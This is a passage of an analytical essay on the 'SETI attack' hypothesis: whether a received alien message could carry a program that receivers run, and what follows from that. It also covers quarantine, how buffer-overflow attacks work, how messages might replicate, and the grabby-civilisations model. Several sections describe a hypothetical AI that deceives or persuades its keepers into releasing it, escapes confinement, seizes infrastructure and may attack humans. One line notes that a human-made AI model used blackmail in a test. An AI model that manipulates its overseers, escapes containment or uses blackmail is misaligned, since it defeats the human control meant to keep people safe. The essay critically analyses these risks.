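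Wright and colleagues reply that no country could keep the message to itself. Astronomers need large, costly telescopes to search for unknown signals, but once they know a signal's position and frequency, a receiver for it might cost between tens of thousands and millions of dollars. Many existing satellite dishes could receive it. Wright and colleagues also think that a government might prefer the prestige of announcing the discovery to the advantage of hiding it. They cite ITER, a fusion project in which the United States, China and other countries share their results under a treaty. They concede that leaders might wrongly believe a monopoly was possible and act on that belief.

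If they are right that the signal would be easy to receive, a monopoly and universal restraint both become less likely, because many more groups could obtain the program. Garrett argues that a state could profit from a signal without controlling it, by decoding and applying the content before anyone else. He adds that large companies have the computing power and AI skills to compete, that some also have networks of ground stations, and that they have no duty to disclose what they find. The project A Sign in Space took steps to pre-empt commercial interest even in its invented message.

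The two papers also cite advanced AI in support of opposite expectations. Wright and colleagues name AI and fusion as fields in which countries have responded to the danger of monopoly by cooperating. Garrett, writing four years later, uses AI as an example of competition between states and between companies.

### Running a program on purpose

Many objections to the idea of a SETI attack concern accidental execution, in which a signal takes over a computer that is only meant to store or analyse it. Carrigan raised this possibility when the SETI@home project was sending telescope data to millions of volunteers' home computers. According to Turchin, programmers answered that computers keep data and programs in separate parts of memory, and that nobody could guess the structure of human software without having seen it. Carrigan's *The Ultimate Hacker* describes the objection as a claim that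 the peculiarities of human computers form "an impenetrable firewall".

Readers of Schneier's post gave further reasons for doubt. One wrote that a malware author needs a copy of the target's operating system to study and a suitable computer for testing. Another raised the problem of distance. A sender 15 light years away could know only about software in use 15 years earlier, and its signal would take another 15 years to arrive, so the attack would target machines three decades out of date.

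These are strong arguments against accidental infection, but they don't apply to a Trojan horse, which people run deliberately. If the receivers simulate the sender's own simple machine, the sender doesn't need to know anything about the receivers' computer. Clive Robinson, another of Schneier's readers, made this point by noting that all universal computers are equivalent. He concluded that a program on an isolated machine could do harm only with human help. Turchin also finds direct infection implausible but thinks human help would be easy to get.

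To attack an unknown computer, the sender must know its processor, its operating system, the software that handles the signal and a particular flaw in that software. The harmful data must also pass unchanged through whatever receivers and file formats astronomers use. Writing a program for willing users is easier because the sender needs only to teach them arithmetic and logic. The users will also repair gaps and correct errors because they want the program to work.

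The sender's ignorance still gives the receivers some protection after the program starts. A program on an imitated machine receives only the inputs people give it, and at first it can affect the world only through the outputs they read. To do more, it needs people to answer its questions, supply data about the Earth, or connect it to other systems. The baits Turchin describes are meant to persuade people to start the program and then to keep helping it.

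### Takeover and retransmission

Turchin's account of the takeover assumes that the program becomes far more capable than the people running it. He relies on the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, who argue that a strong AI could deceive humans as easily as an adult deceives a child. In Turchin's scenario, the program might control its own physical infrastructure within weeks of gaining access to the internet. Nobody has tested this claim with an alien program, though it is the most important assumption about AI in the sequence.

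Human-made AI has improved greatly since Turchin published his article in 2018, which makes a highly capable program more plausible. This progress doesn't show that such a program could fit into a radio message, or that it could become so powerful with the hardware and data its receivers gave it. Progress on Earth may also make the attack less likely to succeed. Turchin calls the vulnerable civilisations "naïve" because they have radio telescopes and computers but no powerful AI of their own. He suggests that a civilisation may be vulnerable for only a few decades, because once it has its own AI, it could use it to recognise the trap.

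Turchin's claim that one willing person is enough depends on how capable the program is. If it needs a large computing centre and years of teaching, a curious person can start it, but others have time to notice and stop it. If a copy on one ordinary computer could act without further help, everyone else's refusal to run it would be useless.

In the final stage, the program turns material from the Solar System, possibly including the Earth and its people, into a transmitter and sends the same message to other stars. Turchin doesn't assume that the program would set out to kill humans, but he thinks it might attack them first to prevent them from fighting back. This stage requires engineering on a scale that nobody has attempted, and a program whose goals include passing the message on. If this stage failed, people on Earth would still have lost control to the program, but the message would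 not spread from here.

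## Can a received message be examined safely?

Richard Carrigan also feared that a signal could infect the computers astronomers use to record and analyse it, even if nobody chose to run an alien program. In *The Ultimate Hacker* he suggested ways to test whether this could happen and to clean signals before anyone studied them.

SETI@home worried Carrigan most, since it sent telescope data to volunteers all over the world. Sample (2005), in *Scientists, be on guard ... ET might be a malicious hacker*, reports that Carrigan wanted SETI scientists to build a quarantine into their network to trap a damaging signal before it reached the internet. The quarantine Carrigan had in mind was something like the isolation of the first Moon rocks in 1969, according to the SETI League's *Computer Security Expert Rejects Hacker Hypothesis* (2005). He thought a signal might do this damage even if its sender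 meant no harm.

In *Keeping watch for interstellar viruses*, a 2003 Space.com article, Carrigan said that astronomers wouldn't need too many precautions to handle a beacon that repeats less than a hundred kilobytes every ten seconds or so. He was more concerned about messages so large that nobody could see their purpose by looking through them. A sender would almost certainly compress such a message, and would have to include instructions for unpacking it. Carrigan hoped that experts on computers, languages and signals would hold a workshop on the problem before the Allen Telescope Array, a new SETI instrument, began serious work.

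People can generally check a short message more thoroughly than a long one, but a short message can still be dangerous. Rachel Reddick deciphered about 9 kilobytes in twelve hours, mostly by hand. At her pace, one person could get through 100 kilobytes in about 130 hours. Turchin's lowest estimate for the size of a seed AI is also 100 kilobytes, and the Slammer worm, which spread across the internet in 2003, was only 376 bytes long.

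### Attacking a computer the sender has never seen

Computer security specialists were unimpressed by Carrigan's warning. Schneier, in *A Science-Fiction Movie-Plot Threat*, called it the most bizarre movie-plot threat to date. Marcus Leech, a former security area director of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, calculated the odds in *Testing the SETI-Hacker Hypothesis*.

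He considered a buffer overflow, a flaw that human attackers often exploit. A program sets aside a block of memory, the buffer, for incoming data. If it doesn't check the length of the data, the excess spills into neighbouring memory and may overwrite the return address, the location where the processor continues when the current routine ends. An attacker who replaces that address with the location of the incoming data can make the processor run those data as a program.

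Leech generously assumes that the aliens have worked out from Earth's television and radio that humans use binary computers, eight-bit bytes and memory addresses of about 32 bits. He also assumes that they can send 100 kilobits a second and that the astronomers record every bit. However, the aliens don't know how the astronomers' software arranges its memory. Leech puts the number of possible arrangements at 100 million and the number of possible return addresses at a billion, so each attempt has about one chance in 10¹⁷ of diverting the processor. Trying every combination would take roughly 80 million years, even at only 256 bytes per attempt.

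Human attackers without a copy of the program can shorten this search by probing the target and seeing how it reacts, but a sender many light years away gets no such feedback.

The diverted processor must then find a working program in the data. Leech allows 800 bytes for a program that spreads and then destroys, guesses that a billion such programs exist, and assumes the aliens pick the bytes at random. He puts the chance of the whole attack succeeding at one in 10²⁰⁰⁸. But there are about 10¹⁹²⁷ sequences of 800 bytes, and he uses 10²⁰⁰⁰. On his own assumptions, the chance should be nearer one in 10¹⁹³⁵.

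His guess of a billion working programs is also much too low. If one of them had ten bytes it didn't need, those bytes could hold anything, and that program alone would have about 10²⁴ working versions. Competent programmers also wouldn't pick bytes at random, though they would still have to guess the processor's instructions, the operating system and the way computers on Earth communicate. Leech names eleven network designs that humans used besides the one that now runs the internet.

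The figure of one in 10¹⁷ is more useful than the enormous one because it comes from particular unknowns that a critic can dispute. Leech also assumes that the aliens are not vastly cleverer than humans, but greater intelligence would help them less than it might seem. The facts they lack are largely historical accidents, which nobody can deduce from the laws of physics. The eight-bit byte, for example, owes a good deal to the number of letters in the English alphabet.

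The delay in any exchange would leave an attack years out of date, and it also reduces the number of stars from which an attack could already have come. Carrigan counted about 400 stars within 50 light years, the distance Earth's early broadcasts had travelled by 2003, and said that anyone living there might have answered at once. But an answer takes as long to come back, so by 2003 one could have arrived only from within 25 light years. That region has an eighth of the volume, so it would contain about 50 of the 400 stars.

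Andrew Siemion, of the Berkeley SETI group, told io9 that his group's software never executes the data it receives, but he conceded that it doesn't check the data as rigorously as a security-conscious programmer would for an internet application. He could imagine an overflow attack by aliens with very deep knowledge of his systems, but he thought such aliens would do better to attack satellite ground stations or mobile phones, which are far more numerous.

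A reader of Centauri Dreams concluded that if a signal did work as a virus, that would be strong evidence that it came from Earth, so investigators should suspect a human hacker first.

### Do telescopes keep the details?

Seth Shostak had a different reason for not worrying. He told Space.com that all radio SETI experiments average the incoming signal over seconds or minutes, which smooths away any detailed message. SC Media's *ET could hack internet* quotes him comparing this averaging to "a microbe filter". He made an exception for optical searches, which could in principle record flashes of laser light as ones and zeros.

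Averaging destroys a message. At 100 kilobits a second, ten seconds of signal contain a million bits. An instrument that averages over those ten seconds records the signal's strength at each frequency but loses the order of the bits.

But Shostak was wrong to say that all radio experiments did this. The exception was the project that worried Carrigan. *SETI@home* (Korpela, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) explains that the project recorded the telescope's output without averaging it. Software then cut the recording into slices about 10 kilohertz wide and 107 seconds long and sent them to more than 100,000 home computers. An archive still holds about a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of the raw data.

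The slicing itself gave some protection. A message at 100 kilobits a second would spread over roughly 100 kilohertz, so each slice would contain only about a tenth of its frequency range. A slow message, at the 100 bits a second that Turchin assumes, would fit within the frequency range of a single slice, which would contain about 10,700 bits of it. Even then, the volunteer's computer would hold those bits only as noisy measurements of the radio wave, almost 100 for each bit. A processor couldn't run the bits in that form, and the SETI@home program only did arithmetic on the measurements.

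Searches now keep more raw data. MacMahon and Czech (2026) describe the largest current programme in *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen*. In its early surveys at Green Bank, the programme usually deleted the raw recordings after reducing them to smaller files. It now keeps and publishes about a petabyte of raw data a year across all its telescopes, about as much as a single radio telescope with the right recorder can produce in a day. *The Breakthrough Listen Search for Intelligent Life* (2019) adds that researchers have used the programme's data to develop software that recognises a signal's modulation, the way it carries information.

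Which data the programme keeps matters more than how much it keeps. At the MeerKAT array in South Africa and the Very Large Array in New Mexico, automatic systems search for candidate signals and save a small piece of raw data, called a "stamp", around each one. The detail they discard is mostly from places where they found nothing. A stamp could still miss the message if the sender put the information at a different frequency from the beacon that the system detected.

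Some searches still work as Shostak described. *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars* (2026) relies on surveys that add up all the radio power in a broad band, whatever its modulation. Recording a message is also easier than extracting it. According to *Isolating Broadband Radio Technosignatures (BRaTs)* (2026), most surveys still look for narrow tones, and recovering an unknown waveform requires searching through many possible signal structures.

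Averaging can protect astronomers only until they detect a signal. After a confirmed detection, they would point suitable telescopes at the source to record the message in as much detail as they could, and the danger would then come from their efforts to read it.

### Why Hippke and Learned think cleaning is impossible

Hippke and Learned accept that people could in principle study any message on paper, and with a simple message this is practical. The 1.9 million bits of Heller's challenge form a few black-and-white pictures, which anyone can print. A printed picture can do harm only through its meaning. Large technical diagrams, long equations and algorithms are too much to check by hand, so receivers would need a computer.

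Hippke and Learned then argue that reading a complex message on a computer can amount to running it. Their example is TeX, a typesetting system that turns typed commands into printed formulas. TeX is Turing-complete, which means it can express any computation. A document written in TeX is therefore a program, and it might contain a virus. Compression creates a similar problem. If the sender has compressed the message, the receivers have to carry out the sender's decompression instructions, perhaps billions of them, which only a machine can do.

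Carrigan proposed examining a message on an isolated computer. Hippke and Learned imagine an extreme version, a computer in a box on the Moon, with fusion bombs that the researchers can set off remotely. The box contains an artificial intelligence that has offered to answer questions. Hippke and Learned cite research on AI confinement that suggests a sufficiently intelligent program could persuade or trick its keepers into releasing it. If the keepers refused to talk to it, they would gain nothing from the experiment. News of the experiment might also get out, and part of the public could then demand the program's release.

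Garrett broadly agrees about quarantine. He told Cooper that researchers might study a download on a machine with no network connections, but that some risk of an outside connection would probably always remain. Milan Ćirković suggested to io9 that SETI equipment should have no link to other networks, though he admitted that this would be hard to do in practice.

Hippke and Learned conclude that an AI received in a message will eventually escape if it has some chance of escaping in every period. They therefore think that receivers who accept no risk would have to destroy a complex message.

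Hippke and Learned nonetheless "strongly encourage" people to read a message. They can expect an AI to escape and still call the risk very small because an escape does harm only if the program is dangerous, and they think a friendly sender may be much more likely than a malicious one. They give no calculation to support that judgement. Learned was gloomier in his comments to Universe Today, asking whether any society had ever had a good experience after meeting a technologically advanced invader.

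### Is certainty the right standard?

Hippke and Learned are right that no procedure offers certainty, but hardly any precaution does. People run laboratories that study dangerous microbes, even though they can't guarantee that none will ever escape, because they judge the remaining risk acceptable given what they learn. The quarantine of the Moon rocks couldn't have guaranteed safety either. For a message, the useful question is how much risk remains after sensible precautions, and we can't work that out just from knowing that a message is "impossible to clean with certainty".

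Destroying the message wouldn't guarantee safety either. Hippke and Learned say that containment might be possible if only one place receives the message, and only once. If the signal repeats, others, even amateurs, may pick it up after the first recording is deleted. The voluntary rules for SETI researchers also call for sharing recordings. If the most careful laboratories refuse to study the message, the people who do study it may be the least careful.

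### Reading data and running programs

Receivers can use a computer in several ways, which give the sender very different amounts of control. Hippke and Learned, however, move quickly from the need for a computer to the danger of running hostile code.

| What the receivers do | What the sender controls | What could go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measure the signal's strength and frequency | Whether the signal looks artificial | The discovery itself causes alarm |
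| Display the bits as pictures or text | What people see | People believe something false or harmful |
| Unpack the data with software they wrote themselves | The data that go into the software | The data trigger an unknown flaw in the software |
| Run the sender's short program on a simulated machine with strict limits | The calculation, within those limits | The program does more than the receivers realise |
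| Run a program that learns, and talk to it | Answers that fit the people asking | The program persuades someone to remove the limits |

The TeX example applies better to human mathematicians than to astronomers with an alien message. TeX can express any computation because its designer gave it that ability. Receivers would write their own software for whatever notation they found, and could leave out everything the notation didn't need. A program that draws a black square for each 1 and a white square for each 0 does nothing else, whatever bits the sender chose, unless it has a flaw. The sender would have to trigger the flaw without having seen the program, as in Leech's calculation.

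Decompression is a harder case, but Hippke and Learned overstate the difficulty. They are right that no person could carry out billions of steps, but a person can read the few lines of instructions that can produce them. Carrigan thought a sender would benefit from making the decompression method completely clear. Receivers who understand the method can write their own version instead of running the sender's. The Chaffins did something similar with the invented message in A Sign in Space, working out its short rule and running it themselves.

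Short rules are not always harmless, though. Some cellular automata are universal computers, so a pattern of dots can itself be a program, and the receivers have to understand the dots as well as the rule. No general test can predict what every possible program will do. Alan Turing proved this in 1936 for the question of whether a program ever stops.

Receivers don't need such a test if they limit what a program can do. They can choose formats too simple to express a general program, and they can set limits on steps, memory and the kind of output before they start. If a decompression program can only fill in a grid of a million pixels, the worst it can do is draw a misleading picture, as long as the simulated machine has no flaw that lets the program act outside it.

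These limits offer much less protection against a program that learns. Leech's aliens failed largely because they got no feedback, but a program that answers questions gets feedback from every conversation. Cooper notes that a human-made AI model has already used blackmail in a test. Stricter limits would also make the program less useful. An alien librarian, for example, would be of little use if it could only draw pictures. Hippke and Learned's argument is much stronger for such a program than for compressed photographs.

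A considerate sender could spare its receivers part of the problem by leaving code out. Hippke and Learned advise humans to do this when they send messages. The reader of Centauri Dreams expects friendly messages to be fairly simple because their senders would understand the danger. McConnell expects the opposite because compression saves so much transmission time, though a patient sender might accept the delay. Either way, receivers lose little by first reading whatever they can without running code.

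### Does escape become certain with time?

Hippke and Learned's claim that the AI will eventually escape depends on the same formula as the risk from many groups with the same message, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Here *p* is the probability of escape in each period and *n* is the number of periods. The formula treats the periods as independent. For any fixed *p* above zero, the total probability of escape approaches 100 per cent as *n* grows. At 1 per cent a year, it is about 10 per cent after ten years and 63 per cent after a century.

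But the researchers can stop the experiment. If the risk is 1 per cent a year and they stop after five years, the total risk is just under 5 per cent. Stopping works only if they delete or lock away every copy of the program and nobody else runs it.

The risk may also fall over time. If it starts at 1 per cent and halves every year, the total risk stays below 2 per cent, however long the experiment lasts. If it falls more slowly, to a half of 1 per cent in the second year, a third of 1 per cent in the third and so on, escape is eventually certain, but the total risk is only about 5 per cent after a century and 13 per cent after a million years. If the years are independent and escape is not certain in any single year, eventual escape is certain only if the yearly risks add up without limit.

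The risk could fall over time if the keepers came to understand the program and improved its isolation, but it could rise if they grew careless while the program learned more about them. Hippke and Learned have some reason to expect trouble, because an experiment lasting generations has to survive changes of staff, government and public opinion. Running more copies also raises the risk. Ten laboratories that each run the program for ten years, at an independent risk of 1 per cent a year, face the same total risk of 63 per cent as one laboratory running it for a century. The 1 per cent is only an illustration, because nobody has data to estimate the true rate for an alien program.

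All these calculations concern a running program. A stored copy can't persuade anyone, so receivers could read the pictures and text first and leave the program for later generations with better tools. Siemion expects people to be that patient. He told io9 that human cultures have built trust in small steps over decades and centuries, and that trust in an extraterrestrial civilisation might take many millennia. Waiting that long would protect people only if everyone with a copy did it.

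## Would harmful messages outnumber harmless ones?

Receivers who can't tell whether a message is harmful by studying it might still ask how common harmful messages are. Turchin argues that this depends much more on which messages get copied than on how many civilisations are hostile.

He compares the process to an infection. If a million harmless viruses and one dangerous one enter a body, and only the dangerous one multiplies, the body soon contains trillions of copies of it but only a million of the others. A message that makes its receivers send it on would spread similarly, while an ordinary greeting comes only from the civilisation that wrote it. On this view, one civilisation in billions could start the process, even by accident. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) conclude in *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* that self-copying messages should make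 up most of what SETI could find.

### Ten million to one

In his 2018 article, Turchin estimated the size of this advantage. He suggested that humanity spends about one hundred-millionth of its resources on METI, while a captured civilisation, one the program has taken over, might spend a tenth. By these figures, one captured civilisation would transmit as much as ten million ordinary ones.

The earlier draft gives a ratio of a million, but its inputs imply a few hundred thousand. In it, Turchin puts humanity's spending on listening at a millionth of its resources and a captured civilisation's spending at "tens of percent". Spending on listening is also weak evidence of how much a civilisation sends.

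The later estimate still assumes that all other civilisations transmit as little as Earth does. The result depends on the average for ordinary civilisations, and a few generous broadcasters could raise that average far above Earth's level. The table shows the share of all transmitted power that would come from captured civilisations under different assumptions. In every case, all civilisations are assumed to have equal resources, and each captured civilisation is assumed to spend a tenth of its resources on sending.

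| Ordinary civilisations | One captured per 1,000 ordinary | One per million | One per billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All transmit as little as Earth | 99.99% | 91% | 1% |
| One in 1,000 spends 1% of its resources on sending | 91% | 1% | 0.001% |
| One in 100 spends 10% | 9% | 0.01% | 0.00001% |

Harmful messages therefore outnumber harmless ones only if captures are common enough or altruists rare enough. Turchin is right that a tiny minority can produce most of the signals, but that minority could equally well be altruists.

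The assumption that harmful and harmless senders have equal resources may bias the comparison towards either side. Humans use roughly 20 terawatts of power, and the Sun radiates about 20 trillion times as much. A program that turned a whole planetary system into a transmitter, as in Turchin's scenario, could far exceed the ten-million ratio, but an old and generous civilisation might build on the same scale.

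A transmitter's lifetime also affects how likely we are to detect it. *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (Lacki 2024) gives an example of how observations can favour longer-lived objects. A transmitter that runs for a million years is 10,000 times as likely to be on the air at any given moment as one that runs for a century. A self-copying program might keep transmitting indefinitely, but a library could be broadcast for just as long. In James Gunn's novel *The Listeners* (1972), as Cooper recounts, the senders are extinct and their machines still broadcast everything they knew.

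### When a message spreads

The ratio describes how loudly one captured civilisation would transmit. There would be more than a handful of such civilisations only if each captured more than one other on average, just as a disease becomes an epidemic only if each case infects more than one other.

If this average, *R*, is 0.5, a message that starts with one captured civilisation ends with an average of two, including the first. If *R* is 0.9, the average is ten. If *R* is above 1, the expected number grows with every cycle, though a chain can still die out early by chance. With *R* at 1.1 and independent captures, about four chains in five would die out.

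Turchin (2018) estimates that such messages could have gone through about 50 cycles of replication. Any such estimate depends on assumptions about how long civilisations have existed and how long a cycle takes, including the signal's journey and the wait for someone to receive it. For example, 50 cycles of 100 million years each would take five billion years.

Small differences in *R* have large effects over 50 cycles. If *R* is 0.9, a chain that began with one civilisation would on average have 0.005 captured civilisations in its fiftieth cycle, so it would almost certainly have ended. If *R* is 1.1, the average would be 117. If *R* is 2, the formula gives about 10¹⁵, but the chain would probably run out of new civilisations long before reaching that number.

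The same arithmetic applies to competition between messages. If two versions start equally common and one captures 10 per cent more civilisations in each cycle, it would be 117 times as common as the other after 50 cycles. Turchin infers that humans would most likely meet a very effective version. This requires messages to vary and pass on their variations. Random copying errors would mostly break a program, and a careful sender would correct them, so improvements would probably have to come from captured AIs that redesign the message.

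### What it takes to capture one more

*R* depends on how often a new civilisation within range becomes able to receive the message, how long the transmitter runs, and the chance that the message captures each new civilisation. If one civilisation becomes able to receive it every million years, and each has a 1 per cent chance of being captured, a transmitter would have to run for 100 million years to capture one on average. Neighbouring transmitters would make this harder, because they could capture some of the same civilisations first.

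Turchin argues that a sender can accept many failures, like a fraudster who is satisfied with robbing one person in a hundred. But at that success rate, the message keeps spreading only if each transmitter reaches at least a hundred civilisations that could fall for it. Nobody knows whether that many are within reach, whereas a fraudster has plenty of possible victims.

A civilisation is vulnerable for only a few decades, before it has its own advanced AI, and this also limits *R*. In his draft, Turchin estimated that humanity had about 20 years of vulnerability left, because he expected that by around 2030 an AI ruling the world might be able to enforce a ban on running alien programs. He conceded that an alien AI with millions of years of development behind it might defeat this AI, in which case the vulnerable period could last much longer.

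In a comment on the draft, gwern objected that radio waves do nothing to the billions of dead planets they reach, while a probe could presumably affect any system. Another commenter replied that a sender could use both, with messages adding a few captures to those made by probes.

A short vulnerable period is a bigger problem for a brief transmission than for a permanent one. If a transmitter runs for 1,000 years and a suitable civilisation appears within range once in a million years, the transmission will almost certainly reach no suitable civilisation. A transmitter that never stops is already in the sky when each new civilisation builds its first radio telescope. The civilisation then has to find the signal while it is still vulnerable. The chance of finding it within 20 years is about 18 per cent if the search takes 100 years on average, and about 2 per cent if it takes 1,000. Stronger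 signals and better telescopes would raise these chances.

Turchin tries to avoid this uncertainty by assuming that humanity is a typical civilisation. He reasons that humanity's chance of finding the message in time must be fairly large, because otherwise the attack would generally fail. This argument is circular because it assumes that a successful chain exists, and shows only that such a chain must be easy to find.

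### Why would anyone send such a message?

Turchin lists several hostile motives. A civilisation might want to destroy all possible competitors before they develop, or seize their planets before a rival does. It might also want a base ready for its own spacecraft, which travel more slowly than its signals. These motives are easy to understand, but most require the sender to plan for events thousands or millions of years away.

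Other senders might do harm without caring about their receivers. Turchin imagines a program that builds research probes and reports back to its makers. He also suggests that a civilisation might send copies of its members' minds to become immortal, using Carrigan's figure of about 2.5 gigabytes for one person's memories. At the 100 bits a second that Turchin assumes elsewhere, sending one person would take just over six years. Sending an exabyte, enough for about 400 million people, would take 2.5 billion years, so this motive makes sense only with a far faster transmitter.

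The process might also start without harmful intent. In another of Turchin's examples, copying errors change an innocent research program until it spreads like a cancer. Turchin and Denkenberger add that an extinct civilisation could leave behind a damaged AI with absurd goals. Such accidents could happen to peaceful civilisations too, although a damaged program seems less likely than a carefully designed one to persuade strangers to run it.

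Hopes for benevolent senders are at least as old as these fears. According to *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth* (2018), some optimists imagine that contact could bring advanced knowledge or an invitation to join a "galactic club". Carl Sagan popularised the idea of an Encyclopedia Galactica, a store of everything a civilisation knows. Garrett told Cooper that an alien civilisation might send a language model that would give humans a huge insight into its world.

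Generosity of this kind would require aliens to spend a great deal of time and energy on strangers who might never answer. Cooper and Paul Gilster discuss this difficulty in *SETI and Altruism* (Gilster, 2020). Animals often help their relatives because they share genes with them, but aliens would almost certainly not be related to humans. However, the last row of the table requires only one civilisation in 100 to be generous, so the objection is not decisive.

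### Do peaceful civilisations live longer?

Cooper explains that Sagan believed any species that had lasted long enough to routinely send powerful signals must be peaceful. Korhonen (2013) offers some support in *MAD with Aliens?*, noting that human societies have become less violent and that simulations suggest cooperative civilisations tend to outcompete aggressive ones. Baum and colleagues discuss the related idea that civilisations expanding too fast may exhaust their resources and collapse. Slower ones would survive and could still send messages.

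*Estimating the prevalence of malicious extraterrestrial civilizations* (Caballero, 2022) instead uses human history to estimate how likely humans would be to invade an inhabited planet once they could reach one. The estimate draws on the invasions of the past century, the invaders' military strength and the growth of energy use. By this estimate, a civilisation that humans had contacted is about a hundredth as likely to invade Earth as a planet-killing asteroid is to hit it. The estimate extrapolates from one species to all others, and it covers only invasions, which require far more resources than messages.

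The selection argument holds even if nearly all long-lived civilisations are peaceful. A captured civilisation may have been entirely peaceful before it ran the program, but what it transmits afterwards depends on the program. A civilisation also doesn't have to be hostile as a whole to start a chain. Baum and colleagues point out that an alien population might be as varied as the human one, so a single group could act against the wishes of the rest. Peaceful habits reduce the number of chains that start, but when *R* is well above 1, a few chains are enough for the argument to hold.

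A better objection is that selection favours messages that get repeated, whether or not they do harm. A useful encyclopedia that included a request to pass it on could also spread from star to star. Its readers would have no reason to fight it or warn others. It could also be useful to civilisations that already had advanced AI, so its spread wouldn't depend on reaching them in the few decades before they developed it.

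Turchin considers a milder program that only builds a transmitter beyond the orbit of Pluto and leaves its hosts alone. He expects more destructive programs to outcompete it, because a program that uses all the matter and energy of a planetary system can transmit more powerfully, and because hosts who survive might destroy the transmitter. His reasoning is plausible for a program its hosts never wanted, but much weaker for one they value, since they might maintain the transmitter themselves. Which kind would prevail depends on whether greater transmitting power outweighs the hosts' willing cooperation, and nobody has data on either.

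### The quiet sky

If self-copying messages had been spreading for billions of years, and each captured civilisation had used much of its planetary system to transmit, the sky should be full of strong signals. Astronomers have found none. In *The Search For Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, Brin argues that searches have already ruled out conspicuous "tutorial beacons" that would teach every new civilisation. He also cites Frank Drake's admission that the negative results imply that no large number of civilisations has been transmitting at many frequencies, at least recently.

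SETI researchers reply that they have examined only a tiny part of the possible combinations of direction, frequency and coding. This is a good reason to search for faint or unusual signals, but it supports Turchin's argument less well, because a message that needs to be found within a few decades should be easy to find. It is also harder to explain why nobody has noticed the chain if it has been very successful.

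Turchin makes a similar admission. He thinks an advanced civilisation could have filled the galaxy with self-copying robots within a few million years, and that this would be more reliable than sending messages. Since nobody has stopped humanity from developing, he concludes that there are no SETI attacks inside the Milky Way, and that they would make sense only over tens or hundreds of millions of light years.

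Such distances make the scheme far harder, because a signal that spreads out evenly is a trillion times weaker after 100 million light years than after 100. Turchin suggests that a sender might vary the light of a galaxy's active nucleus or aim a narrow beam. But he notes that a sender using a beam wouldn't know where its target would be millions of years later, and that anyone able to control a galaxy's nucleus might also be able to build ships that travel at nearly the speed of light. He says these considerations make an attack much less likely, but not impossible.

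*R* is also smaller if civilisations are rare, because each transmitter has fewer targets. Turchin and Denkenberger expect fewer than one civilisation per galaxy, and Turchin suggests in his draft that humanity is probably alone in the visible universe. He also says there that the danger extends across billions of galaxies only if they contain at least one civilisation each on average. His view that civilisations are so rare therefore conflicts with the conditions his argument needs.

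Astronomers have detected no broadcasts in the Milky Way, but other galaxies may have many. Lacki shows that if societies can multiply by travelling between stars, the number of broadcasts could differ between galaxies by many orders of magnitude. A large galaxy is more likely to contain a society that starts to spread, and has more stars for that society to reach. The average number of detected broadcasts can then rise with the square of a galaxy's stellar mass, so a galaxy with ten times the mass would have a hundred times as many on average. Lacki concludes that astronomers should favour large galaxies in their searches. If messages can multiply in a similar way, astronomers would also be most likely to find a harmful one in those galaxies.

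## Could a signal arrive before its senders do?

Turchin's scheme works best between galaxies, but he accepts that such a SETI attack would be useless if aliens could cross intergalactic space at nearly the speed of light. They would arrive almost as soon as the first sign of them, and a civilisation that has already settled a region doesn't need to trick anyone there into building a transmitter. He thinks the attack makes sense if ships reach only a tenth to a half of the speed of light and civilisations are typically about a hundred million light years apart. It could also make sense within one galaxy if nobody can travel between stars.

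### The gap between signals and ships

Suppose a civilisation starts transmitting and expanding in every direction at the same moment. After a time *t*, its signals fill a sphere of radius *ct*, where *c* is the speed of light. Its settlers travel at a lower speed *v* and fill a sphere of radius *vt*. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the settlers occupy (*v*/*c*)³ of the signal sphere. The remaining share, 1 − (*v*/*c*)³, is a shell in which anyone listening could receive a message before the ships arrive.

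| Speed of expansion | Share of the signal sphere that ships have not reached | Signal's head start over 100 million light years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1*c* | 99.9% | 900 million years |
| 0.5*c* | 87.5% | 100 million years |
| 0.8*c* | 48.8% | 25 million years |
| 0.9*c* | 27.1% | 11 million years |
| 0.99*c* | 3.0% | 1 million years |

The share doesn't depend on how long ago the expansion began. At 0.9*c* the shell takes up a tenth of the radius but more than a quarter of the volume, because a sphere's outer layers hold the most volume.

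Even a thin shell can contain many galaxies. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, assumes roughly one galaxy in every 100 cubic megaparsecs (a megaparsec is 3.26 million light years). At that density, a signal sphere with a radius of a billion light years contains about 1.2 million galaxies, and at 0.99*c* about 36,000 of them lie in the shell. But a galaxy at that distance stays in the shell for only about ten million years, and a new civilisation would have to appear there within that time to receive the message before the senders arrive.

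The expansion of the universe makes the head starts in the table somewhat too short, but it doesn't change the shares. *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations* (Olson, 2015) uses distances that stretch with the universe. On that scale, we can see a civilisation that hasn't reached us only if it began farther away than its ships could have travelled by now, but nearer than light could have travelled in that time.

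### A universe that is filling up

The shell matters to people on Earth only if some expanding civilisation began close enough and early enough. S. Jay Olson modelled such civilisations in several papers. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) later presented a simpler model with three adjustable numbers. Its "grabby" civilisations expand at one common speed, visibly change the space they control, and last until another such civilisation displaces them. No civilisation like ours can appear inside their territory. The common speed is a simplification, which *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) justifies by arguing that ambitious civilisations would all face roughly the same practical speed limit for spacecraft.

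Hanson and colleagues assume that life must pass several "hard steps" on the way to technology, each so improbable that it would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of passing *n* such steps in a time *T* is then proportional to *T*ⁿ. Their middle estimate for *n* is six, based partly on how soon life appeared on Earth and how long the planet will stay habitable, and they consider values from three to twelve plausible.

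With a power of six, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as the Earth has a million times the chance of producing a civilisation. About 95 per cent of stars outlast the Sun, and some last roughly two thousand times as long. If their planets can support life, nearly all civilisations should appear in the distant future. By this calculation, more than 99 per cent of advanced life should arise after today, unless the power is below three and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. Humans therefore seem to have arrived very early.

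Grabby civilisations would explain this. If they will soon fill the universe, a civilisation can find itself in empty space only if it appears before they reach it. To estimate how often grabby civilisations begin, Hanson and colleagues assume that the present is a typical date for one to do so. They conclude that such civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and that humanity's descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

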